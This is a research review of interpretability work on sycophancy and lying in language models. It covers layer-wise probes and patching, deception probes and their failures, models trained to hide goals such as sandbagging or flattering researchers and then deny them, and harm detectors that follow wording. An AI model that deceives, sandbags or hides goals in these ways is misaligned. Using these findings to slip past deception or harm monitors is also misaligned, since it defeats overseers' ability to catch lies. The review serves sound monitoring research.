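| Source of the wrong answer | Yield | Onset layer | Frozen probe at the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
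| Three models' weak arguments, as the output of a tool | 99.75% | 14 | 0.5% |
| Three models' strong arguments, as the output of a tool | 98% | 16 | 0.8% |
| The same arguments, as the model's own earlier turns | 97.75% | 17 | 1.5% |
| The same arguments, in the user's message | 75.75% | 17 | 18.8% |
| The user alone, insistently | 44% | none | 35.5% |
| Three weak arguments without names or a claim of agreement | 10.25% | none | 88.5% |

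Here, yield is the share of questions whose activation at layer 25 is closer to the typical activation for the wrong answer than to the typical activation for the correct answer. It does not measure how often the model wrote the wrong answer.

An accuracy of 1.5 percent can't come from noise, so the probe is still picking up a signal, but one that now predicts the wrong letter. In the training prompts, the correct letter was also the letter the model was about to output, so a probe could learn either one. Under pressure the two differ, and the probe predicts the output letter. In the Alice and Bob experiment, however, the classifiers kept tracking the correct answer. A probe labeled "correct answer" can therefore measure content in one setting and intent in another.

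Question selection probably explains much of why Kumarappan and Mujoo found no onset for a single user, while other studies found a clear switch at layers 16 to 19 after one stated opinion. Chen and colleagues kept only questions on which the model adopted the user's wrong answer, while Kumarappan and Mujoo kept all 400. Kumarappan and Mujoo count an onset when the wrong answer's lead exceeds a small threshold for three layers in a row. If that lead is an average over questions, those on which the model didn't adopt the wrong answer can cancel those on which it did. An onset layer computed this way describes a set of prompts and may not apply to any single prompt.

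Patching pointed to a narrower range of layers. Copying the residual stream from the run without pressure into the run with pressure had no effect at layers 10 to 12. It raised the probability of the correct answer by 0.289 at layer 14 and 0.668 at layer 16, out of a possible 0.764, and by nearly the full amount from layer 18 on. Within this range, the effect came from attention, and the MLPs' contribution was too small to detect.

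In the same study, moving a probe to a new token without retraining it made strong and weak pressure look almost the same. When the researchers removed the words "The correct answer is (" but kept the layer-25 probe fitted with them, yields for all the conditions fell between 43 and 49 percent. In a separate test, refitting the probe at the new position restored the differences, with yields from 8 to 68 percent.

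### The heads that sycophancy shares with lying

A model that agrees with a false claim may have missed the error, or it may have detected it and agreed anyway. Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, searched 12 open models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters for a signal that the claim is wrong. In the first set of prompts, which tests sycophancy, a user states an answer to a trivia question and asks "Am I correct?" In the second set, the model has to judge whether a statement is true or false. Pandey calls the second set "factual lying", although its prompts don't ask the model to deceive anyone.

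For each set, Pandey ranked the attention heads by how much their output differed between right and wrong claims. The two rankings shared between 40 and 87 percent of their top heads, with a median of 67 percent. In Gemma-2-2B, 13 of the top 15 were the same, compared with about one expected by chance. Pandey also prompted seven of the models to lie, and the top heads again overlapped well above chance.

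In Gemma-2-2B, silencing Pandey's shared heads raised agreement with wrong claims from 28 to 81 percent, while accuracy on the true-or-false questions only went from 69 to 70 percent. Silencing the opinion heads made models less sycophantic. The two results are compatible if the opinion heads encode which answer the user prefers and Pandey's heads encode whether the user is wrong. Chen and colleagues also suggest that Pandey's heads reflect truthfulness, not opinion.

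Pandey's contrast can also mix what the model reads with what it is about to say. Gemma usually rejects wrong claims and accepts right ones, so heads that differ between the two may carry the coming "no" or "yes" as well as the error. Qwen3-8B is a cleaner case because it agreed with every wrong claim in the test. A probe trained on its sycophancy prompts could still separate true from false statements, so the error was readable even though it didn't change the reply. Pandey reports AUROCs of 0.83 to 0.85 for this transfer in Qwen3-8B and two other models.

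Silencing the shared heads in Qwen3-8B lowered agreement by 61 percentage points, the opposite of the effect in Gemma. These heads evidently don't play the same role in every model, so a builder can't assume that a strong reading makes agreement less likely.

Training can reduce sycophancy while leaving its internal signal in place. Llama-3.1-70B agreed with 39 percent of wrong claims, while Llama-3.3-70B, which has the same base model but newer post-training, agreed with 3.5 percent. Of the top 72 heads, 57 were shared in the older model and 51 in the newer one. Erasing the sycophancy direction from the residual stream raised agreement by 10.5 points in the older model and 27 in the newer one, so the newer model seems to depend on the signal when it disagrees with the user.

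Genadi and colleagues found less overlap. About a third of their top sycophancy heads were also among the top heads for truthfulness, and the sycophancy and truthfulness directions were slightly opposed (mean cosine −0.22). They studied pushback in which the user doesn't suggest an answer, and they labeled examples by the model's behavior, while Pandey labeled them by whether the user's claim was wrong. The same heads can also write in different directions. When Pandey used opinions with no right answer, such as whether pineapple belongs on pizza, many of the same heads ranked highly, but their direction was nearly perpendicular to the one for factual errors.

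### Sycophancy during reasoning

All the switches so far concern an answer that the model gives immediately or soon after the user objects. Feng and colleagues let models reason first, and used a tuned lens on three of them, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. At each layer they measured

ΔL = logit of the answer given without an opinion − logit of the answer the opinion favors,

so a positive value favors the model's independent answer. They took this reading before any reasoning and at ten points through it, each time adding the words that introduce the final answer.

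Before the reasoning began, ΔL stayed near zero in the early and middle layers and then moved strongly in the later ones, similar to the logit lens results for immediate answers. The tuned lens showed no preference for the user's answer in the early layers, which is expected if the opinion is present there only as a pointer.

The preference could then change in either direction. With Llama-3.1-8B, on questions with a correct answer and an opinion from the user, the researchers counted these outcomes:

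| Immediate answer | Answer after reasoning | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the opinion | Follows the opinion | 187 |
| Follows the opinion | Keeps the independent answer | 165 |
| Keeps the independent answer | Follows the opinion | 69 |
| Keeps the independent answer | Keeps the independent answer | 693 |

Using the immediate answer to predict the reasoned one would have failed on 234 of these 1,114 questions, or 21 percent. A monitor that reads the model's forming answer before the reasoning starts would probably make many of the same errors.

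The lens readings drifted toward the user's opinion when the model gave in and away from it when the model recovered. Part of this pattern is built in, because the researchers sorted the questions by the model's first and last answers, so the readings had to start and end on particular sides. The gradual change in between is more informative. The written reasoning often didn't reflect this change. In most cases where the model recovered, the text neither mentioned the opinion nor gave the suggested answer extra attention.

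Reasoning cut Llama's sycophancy from 50.5 to 25.1 percent on questions Llama had answered correctly, but raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 8.1 to 17.2 percent.

### What each instrument dates

| Instrument | Study | Model | Where the change appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patching with an opinion | Chen and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | From about layer 12 |
| Patching with swapped labels | Chen and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | From layer 17 |
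| Patching under pressure from several models | Kumarappan and Mujoo | Llama-3.1-8B | Layers 14 to 18 |
| Logit lens | Wang and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | Layers 16 to 19 |
| Logit lens | Kumarappan and Mujoo | Llama-3.1-8B | Layers 14 to 17 |
| Tuned lens | Feng and colleagues | Three models | Middle to late layers |
| Linear probes for giving in to pushback | Genadi and colleagues | Gemma-3-4B | Best at layers 10 to 15 |

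The lens results for Llama agree closely, since they all measure when an answer becomes readable as a token. The patching results differ by about two layers, which the choice of measure may partly explain. Chen and colleagues measured a difference between logits, while Kumarappan and Mujoo measured the probability of the correct answer, which hardly changes until the logits are close. With only two candidate answers, if the correct one trails by 6 logits, a patch that recovers 2 closes a third of the gap but raises the probability only from about 0.2 percent to 1.8 percent.

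### What a monitor should read

A sycophancy monitor could read the user's opinion as the model has registered it, the correct answer, or the difference between what the model represents as true and what it is about to output.

In Llama-3.1-8B, the user's opinion is present at the last token from about layer 12, before any answer is readable. A monitor that reads it there would give the earliest warning within a single pass through the model. But users are often right, and a monitor that flags stated opinions would probably flag those cases too. It would also miss cases where the model gives in to "Are you sure?", which names no answer. Patching shows that the opinion signal is behavioral intent in runs where the model gives in, but it might be only input content in runs where the model resists.

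The correct answer is harder to recover. At the last token, the frozen probes and the retrieval heads both follow the user's answer once the model has switched to it. When Kumarappan and Mujoo subtracted the average effect of the pressure at layer 25, the probability of the suggested wrong answer fell by 32.5 percentage points, but the probability of the correct answer rose by only 10.5. Most of the remaining 22 points went to the other two wrong answers, so the subtraction did not uncover an intact correct answer. A probe trained on runs with pressure, or one that reads the tokens of the answer options, might still recover the correct answer.

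Pandey's error signal is a better candidate, although it indicates only that the user is wrong, not what the right answer is. Models such as Llama-3.3-70B rarely agree with wrong claims, so the signal alone would raise too many false alarms, as a harm probe does on requests that the model refuses.

The gap is closest to what a sycophancy alarm is meant to detect. The alarm would fire when the error signal is high and a reading from the retrieval layers, 17 or later in Llama-3.1-8B, favors the user's answer. None of the six studies built one. The error signal also needs to be more accurate, because Pandey estimates that a deployed monitor would need an AUROC of about 0.9 with few false alarms, and the transferred probe's AUROC fell to 0.61 in Qwen2.5-1.5B. For questions with short answers, a simpler check is to ask the model again without the user's opinion and compare the two answers, which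 requires a second run.

How well any of these alarms would work depends on what happens when a model registers a wrong opinion and resists it. None of the six studies measures the registered opinion in that case. Feng and colleagues include many questions on which the model resisted, but their lens shows which answer the model favored, not whether the opinion had reached the last token. Genadi and colleagues compare giving in with holding firm, but only for pushback that names no answer. The frozen probe's 88.5 percent accuracy under weak pressure shows that the correct answer is still represented when the model mostly resists, but not whether the opinion is represented too.

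One result suggests that resistance may begin early. When one of the three other models argued for the correct answer, the rate of yielding fell from 75.75 to 5.25 percent, and patching indicated that layers 14 to 18 stayed close to the state they have without pressure. But that prompt also contained the correct answer, so the result doesn't isolate resistance to a wrong answer.

Chen and colleagues already have the questions needed to test directly whether the opinion heads predict sycophancy. Of the questions that Llama-3.1-8B could demonstrably answer correctly, at least one wrong opinion changed its answer on 32.8 percent. None of the three wrong options changed its answer on the rest, and the researchers set those questions aside. If the opinion heads are just as active on those questions, their activity reflects what the user said, and a monitor must wait until the retrieval layers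 to detect whether the model will follow it. If they are much less active, a reading at layers 12 to 16 could predict sycophancy before an answer forms.

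## Lying: the truth of a statement and the decision to assert a falsehood

Many researchers count a sycophantic model as lying when it agrees with a claim it represents as false, whatever the motive. Pandey's finding that sycophancy and lying share attention heads fits this view. "Deception probes" try to detect lies in a model's activations, but a probe may respond to whether the text is true, whether the prompt asked for a lie, or whether the model is asserting something it represents as false. The first two are input content, and only the third comes close to behavioral intent.

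Suppose a model knows that Paris is the capital of France but wrongly takes Sydney to be the capital of Australia.

| Situation | Reply | Reply is true | Prompt asks for a lie | Model asserts what it takes to be false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France, ordinary question | Paris | Yes | No | No |
| France, told to lie | Lyon | No | Yes | Yes |
| France, told to lie but disobeys | Paris | Yes | Yes | No |
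| France, trained to lie | Lyon | No | No | Yes |
| Australia, ordinary question | Sydney | No | No | No |
| Australia, told to lie | Canberra | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A probe trained only on the first two rows can learn any of the three labels, because all three change together in those rows. Testing the probe on the other rows shows which label it learned.

### Instructed lies in LLaMA-2-70b-chat

Campbell, Ren and Guo (2023), in *Localizing Lying in Llama*, studied a model that lies because it is prompted to. They asked the 80-layer LLaMA-2-70b-chat whether simple statements about cities, animals, science and similar topics were true or false. To keep the statements easy, they used only those that a smaller model classified correctly with a probability above 0.85. In the system prompt, they told the model either to answer honestly or to lie. They also wrote the start of the reply so that the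 next token would be "True" or "False".

With the best prompts, the honest model was right more than 95 percent of the time and the lying model less than 5 percent. Guessing would give about 50 percent, so the lying model must have computed the correct answer and then reversed it.

To find where the reversal happens, Campbell and colleagues trained linear probes on the output of each attention head at the last token to predict whether the statement was true. They trained the probes under the honest prompt and tested them under the lying one. Up to about layer 23 (depth fraction 0.29), many probes still classified statements correctly, some with 90 percent accuracy. In later layers, accuracy fell as low as 10 percent, and probes trained under the two prompts pointed in opposite directions.

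As with Kumarappan and Mujoo's frozen probes, accuracy this far below chance means that the probe now tracks the wrong answer, so it may have learned to detect the word the model is about to output instead of the truth. Campbell and colleagues leave open whether the reversed signal represents truth, an intent to lie or the answer token. Their other measurements suggest that it is not yet the answer in its final form, because attention layers before layer 40 add almost nothing directly to the logits of "True" and "False", and most of the direct contribution comes from layers 45 to 75.

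Patching showed that the layers around the reversal help cause the lie. Copying the attention heads' outputs at layers 19 to 23 from the honest run into the lying run raised accuracy from 2 to 63 percent. The researchers then left out one head at a time and found that only 46 heads, 0.9 percent of the model's total, made any difference. Patching only these heads raised accuracy to 83 percent. Patching them from the lying run into the honest run lowered accuracy from 96.2 to 19.5 percent. Patching the 46 heads also worked with other prompts and topics, though unevenly. With one prompt, the patched lying model matched the honest model's accuracy of 99.1 percent on statements about cities, but with another it reached only 40.2 percent on statements about inventions.

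These results come from patching the last 25 tokens. Patching the 46 heads at the last token alone gave an accuracy of 8.8 percent, compared with 35.2 percent for the last five tokens and 70.4 percent for the last 15. Much of the effect therefore depends on tokens before the one where the answer appears.

Both conditions use the same statements, so a statement's truth cannot explain the difference between honest and lying runs. The instruction differs, so the 46 heads may carry the request to lie, the decision to follow it, or both. One prompt might have helped separate these, because it told the model to swap "True" and "False" without mentioning lies. But the model mostly did not follow it and still labeled 81 to 91 percent of the science statements correctly.

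### Probes trained on contrasting prompts

Anthropic's 2024 sleeper-agent probe, described earlier, can't have been detecting a request to lie, because the model learned its dangerous policy in training, not from an instruction. The probe may still have been detecting the trigger. The test also doesn't depend on whether any statement is true, so it shows that a probe can detect a dangerous mode, which may or may not involve lying.

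Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, addressed lying more directly in 2025 with a probe at layer 22 of 80 in Llama-3.3-70B (0.28). Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, describe the method:

1. The researchers take a factual statement, such as one about the size of the blue whale, and insert it as the model's reply.
2. They make two copies. In one, the system prompt tells the model to pretend to be an honest person, and in the other a deceptive person.
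3. They discard the activations at the end of the statement, so the text the probe sees stops at "The blue whale is the", before it becomes true or false.
4. A logistic regression learns to tell which prompt came first.

The two replies are identical, so the probe can't be telling them apart by whether the text is true. But the label is now the instruction itself, and the model hasn't asserted anything of its own when the probe reads it. The probe may therefore be detecting only the instruction. The evidence that it detects something broader is that it transfers well, with an AUROC above 0.96 in tests where a model concealed insider trading or deliberately underperformed.

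The probe was less effective as an alarm than Apollo first reported. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) found in *Did you lie?* that the released code set the alarm threshold using scores for single tokens, although the probe's score for a reply is an average over tokens. With the threshold corrected to give false alarms on 1 percent of ordinary replies, the share of lies caught in a role-playing test fell from 96 to 73.2 percent.

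### Does the probe read the instruction?

Training on instructed lies may teach a probe to recognize the request instead of the lie. Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 Apollo-style probes on Gemma 2 9B, varying the pair of prompts, the facts, the tokens and the layer. The choice of prompt pair explained 70.6 percent of the variance in AUROC, and the choice of facts 2.5 percent. They conclude that the probes capture an intent to deceive that doesn't depend on the topic. But probes that only recognized a deceptive role in the prompt would show the same pattern.

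One of their examples resembles the row in which the model is told to lie and disobeys. The prompt tells the model to act as a Boeing spokesperson and protect the company's reputation, even by omitting information. A customer asks whether Boeing knew about the 737 MAX's software problems before the crashes. The model answers truthfully, but the standard probe flags the answer as deceptive. The researchers suggest the probe may treat telling the truth as deceptive when the role calls for a lie. A probe trained with prompts about overt lies correctly scores the answer as honest.

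The standard probe's AUROC was 0.374 on the set of pressured answers, so it tended to rank honest replies as more deceptive than lies. It also flagged a lot of harmless fiction.

Natarajan and colleagues then wrote prompt pairs for 16 kinds of deception, such as bluffing, concealment and forgery, and tested the probes on ten datasets. The standard probe's average AUROC was 0.689, and the best single probe chosen in advance reached 0.721. Choosing the best of the 16 for each dataset after seeing the scores gave 0.797. On the pressured answers, prompts about dishonesty under pressure raised the score from 0.374 to 0.697. Concealment prompts worked best for detecting deliberate underperformance.

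Choosing the best probes after seeing the results inflates the average, so the researchers also generated a test set for each kind of deception. The matching probe beat the standard one in 12 of 16 cases but was among the top three in only eight. Different kinds of deception seem to need different probes, though human categories of deception are only a rough guide to choosing them.

### How deception readings change with depth

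Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025), in *Caught in the Act*, compared the accuracy of deception probes across the layers of six Qwen-based models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. Each model wrote arguments for correct and incorrect answers to exam questions, and the probes classified each argument from its last token. Accuracy was near chance in the early layers, peaked about two-thirds of the way through the model and declined slightly toward the end.

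Accuracy also rose with model size. It was below 70 percent in the smallest models, about 80 percent in the chat models with 7 and 14 billion parameters, and about 90 percent in a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model. Some of this trend may arise because larger models followed the instruction to deceive more often, although the researchers filtered out unsuitable arguments. When told to argue deceptively, the smallest Qwen did so in 66.5 percent of its replies and the largest in 79.2 percent. Cooney and colleagues found a similar trend across 31 models with up to a trillion parameters. Probes were better at detecting instructed lies in models that scored higher on a general index of capability.

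The curve in *Caught in the Act* shows where the two kinds of argument are easiest to tell apart, but not what the probes detect. The prompt asks for a wrong answer and the argument defends it, so the instruction, the falsehood of the text and the model's assertion all occur together. Campbell and colleagues patched layers at depth fractions of 0.24 to 0.29, much earlier than the curve's peak. The two studies used different tasks and models, but a state that helps cause a lie could well be easier to read after later layers have built on it.

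Boxo and colleagues also removed a probe's direction from the activations, trained a new probe on what remained, and repeated this until accuracy fell to chance. They found about 20 usable directions in the 3-billion-parameter Qwen and nearly 100 in some larger models. Erasing one deception direction would therefore leave the information readable from many others.

In the middle of a model, the exact layer may matter less than the training examples. The 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B read layers 20, 25 and 31 of 42 (relative depths of 0.48, 0.60 and 0.74), and the choice of layer explained only 2.7 percent of the variance in AUROC. In Llama 3.3 70B, the choice of layer explained 5.8 percent and the prompt pair explained 71.0 percent. Depth may still matter in general. The three Gemma layers all lie in the middle and later part of the network, and including layer 3 would probably have increased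 depth's share.

A further test on Gemma supports the same conclusion. Natarajan and colleagues trained probes on part of each test dataset, still at layer 20, and these probes scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets. Some of that accuracy may come from quirks of each dataset, but layer 20 clearly held enough information to separate the examples. The standard probe failed because it had been trained to detect something else.

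### Lies instilled by training

A model trained to lie can do so without an instruction in its prompt. Cooney and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, made 13 such models from two 27-billion-parameter Qwen models. For each, they wrote a system prompt describing a hidden behavior, collected replies under that prompt, and trained the model on the replies with the prompt removed. One model assumes that the user is a woman and tailors its answers to her, but denies knowing the user's gender when asked. The researchers kept only lies where the model's written reasoning showed the hidden belief.

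Three detectors performed much worse on these lies than on lies the model was prompted to tell. The table gives the median balanced accuracy, which is the average of accuracy on lies and accuracy on honest replies. Random guessing would score 0.5.

| Detector | Prompted lies | Trained lies |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo-style probe | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Probe on the answer to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
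| Classifier on answers to unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

A language model that read the written reasoning scored 0.82, but the comparison favored it because the researchers had used that reasoning to select the lies. The Apollo-style probe's AUROC on trained lies was 0.75, so it still usually ranked lies above honest replies. Its alarm threshold, which came from ordinary conversations, no longer separated the two.

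The missing instruction doesn't fully explain the drop for the Apollo-style probe. When Cooney and colleagues put the gender secret and the order to deny it back into the system prompt, this probe still scored only 0.5. It evidently responds to some requests for deception and not to others. The "did you lie?" probe scored 0.85 with the prompt restored, so for that probe the training does seem to have made the lies harder to detect.

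Other negative results are harder to interpret. *Did you lie?* cites poor results for Apollo-style probes on Claude 3.5 Haiku and near-chance results in many settings from *Liars' Bench* (Kretschmar, Laurito and colleagues, 2025). A detector can only find a lie if the model takes its statement to be false, and a model trained to deny something might believe the denial or produce it by reflex. Cooney and colleagues reviewed seven families of openly available models trained to lie and found limited evidence that most held the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding. Llama 3.3 70B, the most common starting point for these models, also confessed on 17.5 to 20 percent of relevant questions to hidden behaviors it had never learned.

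The researchers tested their own models' beliefs with tasks where a hidden belief would matter without being mentioned. For example, translating a sentence about a trip to the bakery into French requires choosing a masculine or feminine form for the speaker. The gender models built on one base model made the expected assumption in 60 percent of such cases, and those built on the other did so in 78 percent. This is evidence that the models held the belief, but it may have been inactive during some of their denials.

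### The same denial from two models

In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) returned to these models four months later with a larger training set and a more flexible probe. In their clearest test, two models deny having the same hidden goal, but only one has it, so only that model's denial is a lie. With the written reasoning removed, the probe separated the lies from the honest denials with an AUROC of 99.5 percent. It caught 94 percent of the lies while flagging 3 percent of the honest denials.

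Both cases use the same question and the same form of answer, and neither prompt asks for a lie. A reader who saw only one denial couldn't tell whether it was true without knowing how the model had been trained. The denials differ slightly in wording, which could help a classifier, but probably not enough to explain a result this strong.

The probe's training data, called FIBS, also separates lying from the instruction. In half of its 163,016 transcripts, the model asserts something it takes to be false. About three-quarters of the transcripts end with a follow-up question such as "Did you answer accurately?" and the answer "Yes" or "No".

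| First reply | Follow-up answer | Label for the follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | Yes | Honest |
| Honest | No | Falsehood |
| Deceptive | Yes | Falsehood |
| Deceptive | No | Honest |

If all four combinations are equally common, a probe that detects only a deceptive first reply scores at chance, and so does one that detects only "No". To do better, a probe has to combine what was said with what was true. In nearly all of this data, the truth is in the transcript or is common knowledge, but in the hidden-goal test it is only in the model's training.

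The probe is a small transformer that reads six layers, at depth fractions of 0.3, 0.42, 0.55, 0.67, 0.8 and 0.9. In the 64-layer Qwen3.6-27B used for the hidden-goal test, these are roughly layers 19, 27, 35, 43, 51 and 58. The probe combines information across the tokens of the last user message and reply, and then across the six layers.

In the main hidden-goal tests, Hollinsworth and colleagues added the question "Did you respond truthfully?" after the denial and scored the transcript twice, once with each answer inserted:

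contrast = score with "Yes" − score with "No".

After a lie, "Yes" is the false answer, so the contrast should be high. If the two scores are 5 and −2, the contrast is 7. A feature of the conversation that adds 3 to both scores leaves the contrast at 7, so the subtraction removes much of what is unrelated to honesty.

### Checks within a single model

The two-model test compares models with different weights, so a probe could succeed partly by detecting which model the activations came from. Hollinsworth and colleagues therefore also compared denials from a single model, some about its hidden goal and some about goals it didn't have.

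| Hidden behavior | Probe's AUROC | Model's own answer, AUROC | Lies the probe caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends a fictional company, Bird Labs | 1.00 | 0.99 | 94% |
| Steers users away from harming animals | 0.94 | 0.92 | 50% |
| Flatters Anthropic researchers | 0.91 | 0.85 | 42% |
| Invents citations | 0.91 | 0.86 | 37% |
| Promotes itself | 0.90 | 0.91 | 17% |
| Assumes the user is a man | 0.83 | 0.96 | 25% |
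| Assumes the user is a woman | 0.81 | 0.97 | 48% |
| Fails English math questions on purpose | 0.63 | 0.72 | 5% |

The last column uses a threshold that raises false alarms on at most 2 percent of honest denials. At that threshold, the probe missed at least half of the lies for most behaviors, even with AUROCs around 0.9. The third column comes from a much simpler method, which compares how likely the model is to answer "No" or "Yes" to the added question. It did about as well, with a median AUROC of 0.913 against the probe's 0.908. On these lies, asking the model that question and reading its final logits would often be a reasonable alternative to choosing an intermediate layer.

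When questions are compared within one model, the probe could be responding to their topic. The Bird Labs model provides a check because it has its goal only when the system prompt marks the user as an enterprise customer, and it behaves like the original model for free-tier customers. When asked whether it was supposed to mention a particular company, it said no to both customers, but the contrast was 7.5 for the enterprise customer and −14.34 for the free one. Overall, the AUROC for its denials was 0.997 in the enterprise setting and 0.745 in the free setting, where the denials were true. The 0.745 suggests that the topic, or some trace of the goal, still raises the score. But the probe flagged only 2 percent of the true denials, so its output depended mostly on whether the goal was active.

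Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the math result may occur because the model does not represent itself as having the goal while denying it, but the probe may also simply have failed. These lies were also the hardest to detect with a second method, which trains a language model to answer questions about activations. When the researchers placed an example of the model deliberately failing a math question before the denial, the probe's AUROC rose from 0.63 to 0.93. That fits their explanation, but the example also puts evidence of the lie into the text. The two explanations are hard to distinguish without independent evidence of whether the model's belief that it has the goal is active during the denial.

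### Single layers and the timing of the reading

*Telling FIBS* also tested ordinary linear probes on one layer at a time, comparing lies about hidden goals with honest answers to control questions. At the four deeper positions, from 0.55 to 0.9 of the model's depth, their median AUROCs ranged from 0.74 to 0.86, while the six-layer probe reached 0.94. The "did you lie?" probe of Cooney and colleagues had scored 0.75. A single layer can therefore beat the earlier result, but a poor choice of layer can lower the AUROC by 0.12. This comparison kept the written reasoning in the transcript, which often includes the hidden goal, so it is weaker evidence about beliefs than the tests without that reasoning. It also gives only the range across layers, not which depth was best.

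All six layers, including the one at 0.3, carried some signal on the training data. The highest loss for a linear probe at any of them was 0.51, compared with about 0.69 for a probe that always guessed. The section on choosing a layer covers designs that combine several layers.

The successful probes in *Telling FIBS* read activations after the model has written its denial, and in the main tests the researchers also supplied the "Yes" or "No". Those activations can't have caused the denial, so they are better evidence that the model represents its earlier statement as false than that it is about to lie. Such a probe is therefore suitable for checking a finished reply before a user sees it. The best evidence about the state that produces a lie is still the patching in LLaMA-2-70b-chat, where the prompt had asked for the lie. A stronger test would patch activations between two runs like those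 of the Bird Labs model, in which the question stays the same and only one denial is a lie.

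## Malicious-prompt detectors that follow the wording

Deception probes can respond to an instruction in the prompt instead of to a lie. Detectors of malicious prompts can fail in a simpler way, by responding to a request's wording instead of its meaning. Researchers often say that these detectors detect "malicious intent". By this they mean the purpose of the person who wrote the prompt, which is input content and not the model's behavioral intent.

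### Cleaned and paraphrased prompts

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, tested a common design. They stored the residual stream at the last token of each prompt, usually at the last layer, and trained a support vector machine, a type of classifier, to separate malicious prompts from harmless ones. Accuracy exceeded 98 percent on held-out prompts from the training datasets. But across seven models with 4 to 72 billion parameters, the classifiers caught only 0 to 43 percent of the prompts in two sets of malicious prompts from other sources. A much simpler classifier that counted words and short phrases, without using a language model, scored 84 to 100 percent on prompts from the training datasets.

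To find out what the probes had learned, the researchers used GPT-4o to replace the harmful words in the malicious prompts with harmless ones while keeping the grammar, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". GPT-4o then paraphrased the cleaned prompts. The table gives accuracy for one malicious dataset, AdvBench.

| Model | Original | Cleaned | Cleaned and paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|
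| Gemma-3-4B | 99.0% | 24.4% | 82.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.5% | 20.6% | 96.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 99.5% | 26.4% | 99.8% |

The cleaned prompts are harmless, so an accuracy of 20.6 percent means the probe wrongly flagged the other 79.4 percent as malicious. Across four malicious datasets, cleaning lowered accuracy by 63 to 91 percentage points. The recovery after paraphrasing suggests the probes had learned how malicious requests are typically phrased.

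The recovery could also have occurred because the probe treats any unfamiliar phrasing as harmless, as the same kind of probe may have done when it missed most malicious prompts from unfamiliar datasets. Some of the replacements were also strange. The instructions to GPT-4o suggested turning "launder money" into "lauder clothes", which a model could reasonably represent as a misspelling of the original. A test without rewritten text avoids both problems. In that test, the probes raised false alarms on 40 to 80 percent of harmless questions with alarming vocabulary, such as how to kill a Python process.

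Wang and colleagues also compared three layers, training on one pair of datasets and testing on AdvBench prompts the probes had not seen.

| Model | First layer | Middle layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 24.0% | 38.4% | 34.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 23.3% | 31.7% | 41.7% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 32.5% | 46.0% | 43.4% |

Depending on the layer, the share of attacks caught varied by 14 to 18 points, but even the best layer missed more than half. The first layer scored 94 to 98 percent on familiar data, although a model has combined very little context by that point. A high score on familiar data therefore requires little understanding of the request. The comparison did not include the cleaned prompts, and it covered only three layers, so a layer between them might do better.

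When Wang and colleagues asked the models directly whether prompts were safe, the models answered correctly at least 96.5 percent of the time. The researchers conclude that the models understand harmfulness and the probes fail to use that understanding. But they asked only about prompts from the original datasets, where word choice is already a good guide to harmfulness. Asking the question may also lead a model to form a judgment that it doesn't form when it only reads a request.

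### An AUROC below 0.10

*The Illusion of Intent* (2026) reports a more extreme failure. Its linear probes separated malicious from harmless prompts with an AUROC of 1.0 in several models. Removing the words that best predicted the label lowered the AUROC to below 0.10.

An AUROC this far below 0.5 means the probe still separates the two groups but ranks them in reverse. Counting words can produce this result. Suppose a probe adds 3 points for each alarming word and subtracts 1 for each polite word. The malicious prompts each contain two alarming words and three polite ones, so they score 3. The harmless prompts each contain one polite word, so they score −1. Without the alarming words, the malicious prompts score −3 and rank below every harmless one, which gives an AUROC of 0.

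An attacker who avoided the expected words would then look safer than an ordinary user. Any threshold low enough to catch the attack would also flag nearly all harmless prompts. Reversing the probe's sign would correct the ranking on the altered prompts but make it wrong on the original ones.

The reversed ranking is stronger evidence of a shortcut than the drop in score. Deleting "bomb" from a request can remove its malice as well as a keyword, and a detector that tracked meaning would then score about 0.5. But it should not rank the altered prompts as safer than harmless ones.

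The paper's second test uses a contrast set of harmless and malicious prompts that use the same words for different purposes. One prompt might ask how to reset the password on one's own account, and another how to reset it on a former partner's account. Standard probes showed further weaknesses on these prompts. Training on such pairs substantially improved performance in a small pilot study, which suggests that probes can learn more than vocabulary from better examples. This training would still make a probe better at detecting the user's purpose, not at predicting the model's response.

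### Safety evidence across layers and benchmarks

A single layer may be a poor place to look for meaning if the evidence is spread across many. Sim and Park (2026), in *Geometry-Lite*, studied how evidence about a prompt's safety develops through nine chat models with 1.2 to 70 billion parameters. At each layer, they measured which side of a boundary the stream at the last prompt token fell on, and how far away it was. One of their three measures uses the average activations of safe and unsafe training prompts:

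margin = distance to the unsafe average − distance to the safe average.

If the distances are 5 and 3, the margin is 2, and the prompt looks safe at that layer. Of the other two measures, one uses the nearest training examples and the other uses a linear probe. Sim and Park then described each prompt's margins by their level, their changes between layers and the shape of their curve across all layers. A logistic regression combined these features into one score. The table gives the average AUROC on seven safety benchmarks, first with all seven in the training data and then with the tested benchmark left out.

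| Features | Familiar benchmarks | Unseen benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Best single layer | 0.941 | 0.842 |
| Level only | 0.954 | 0.898 |
| Changes between layers only | 0.900 | 0.795 |
| Shape only | 0.851 | 0.776 |
| All three | 0.955 | 0.898 |

The evidence that a prompt is malicious comes mainly from how far it stays on the unsafe side and for how many layers. Once the level is known, movement between layers adds almost nothing to the AUROC. This is a reason for caution about detectors such as Mohammad's, which rely on how a harm reading rises with depth. Combining layers helped more on unseen benchmarks than on familiar ones.

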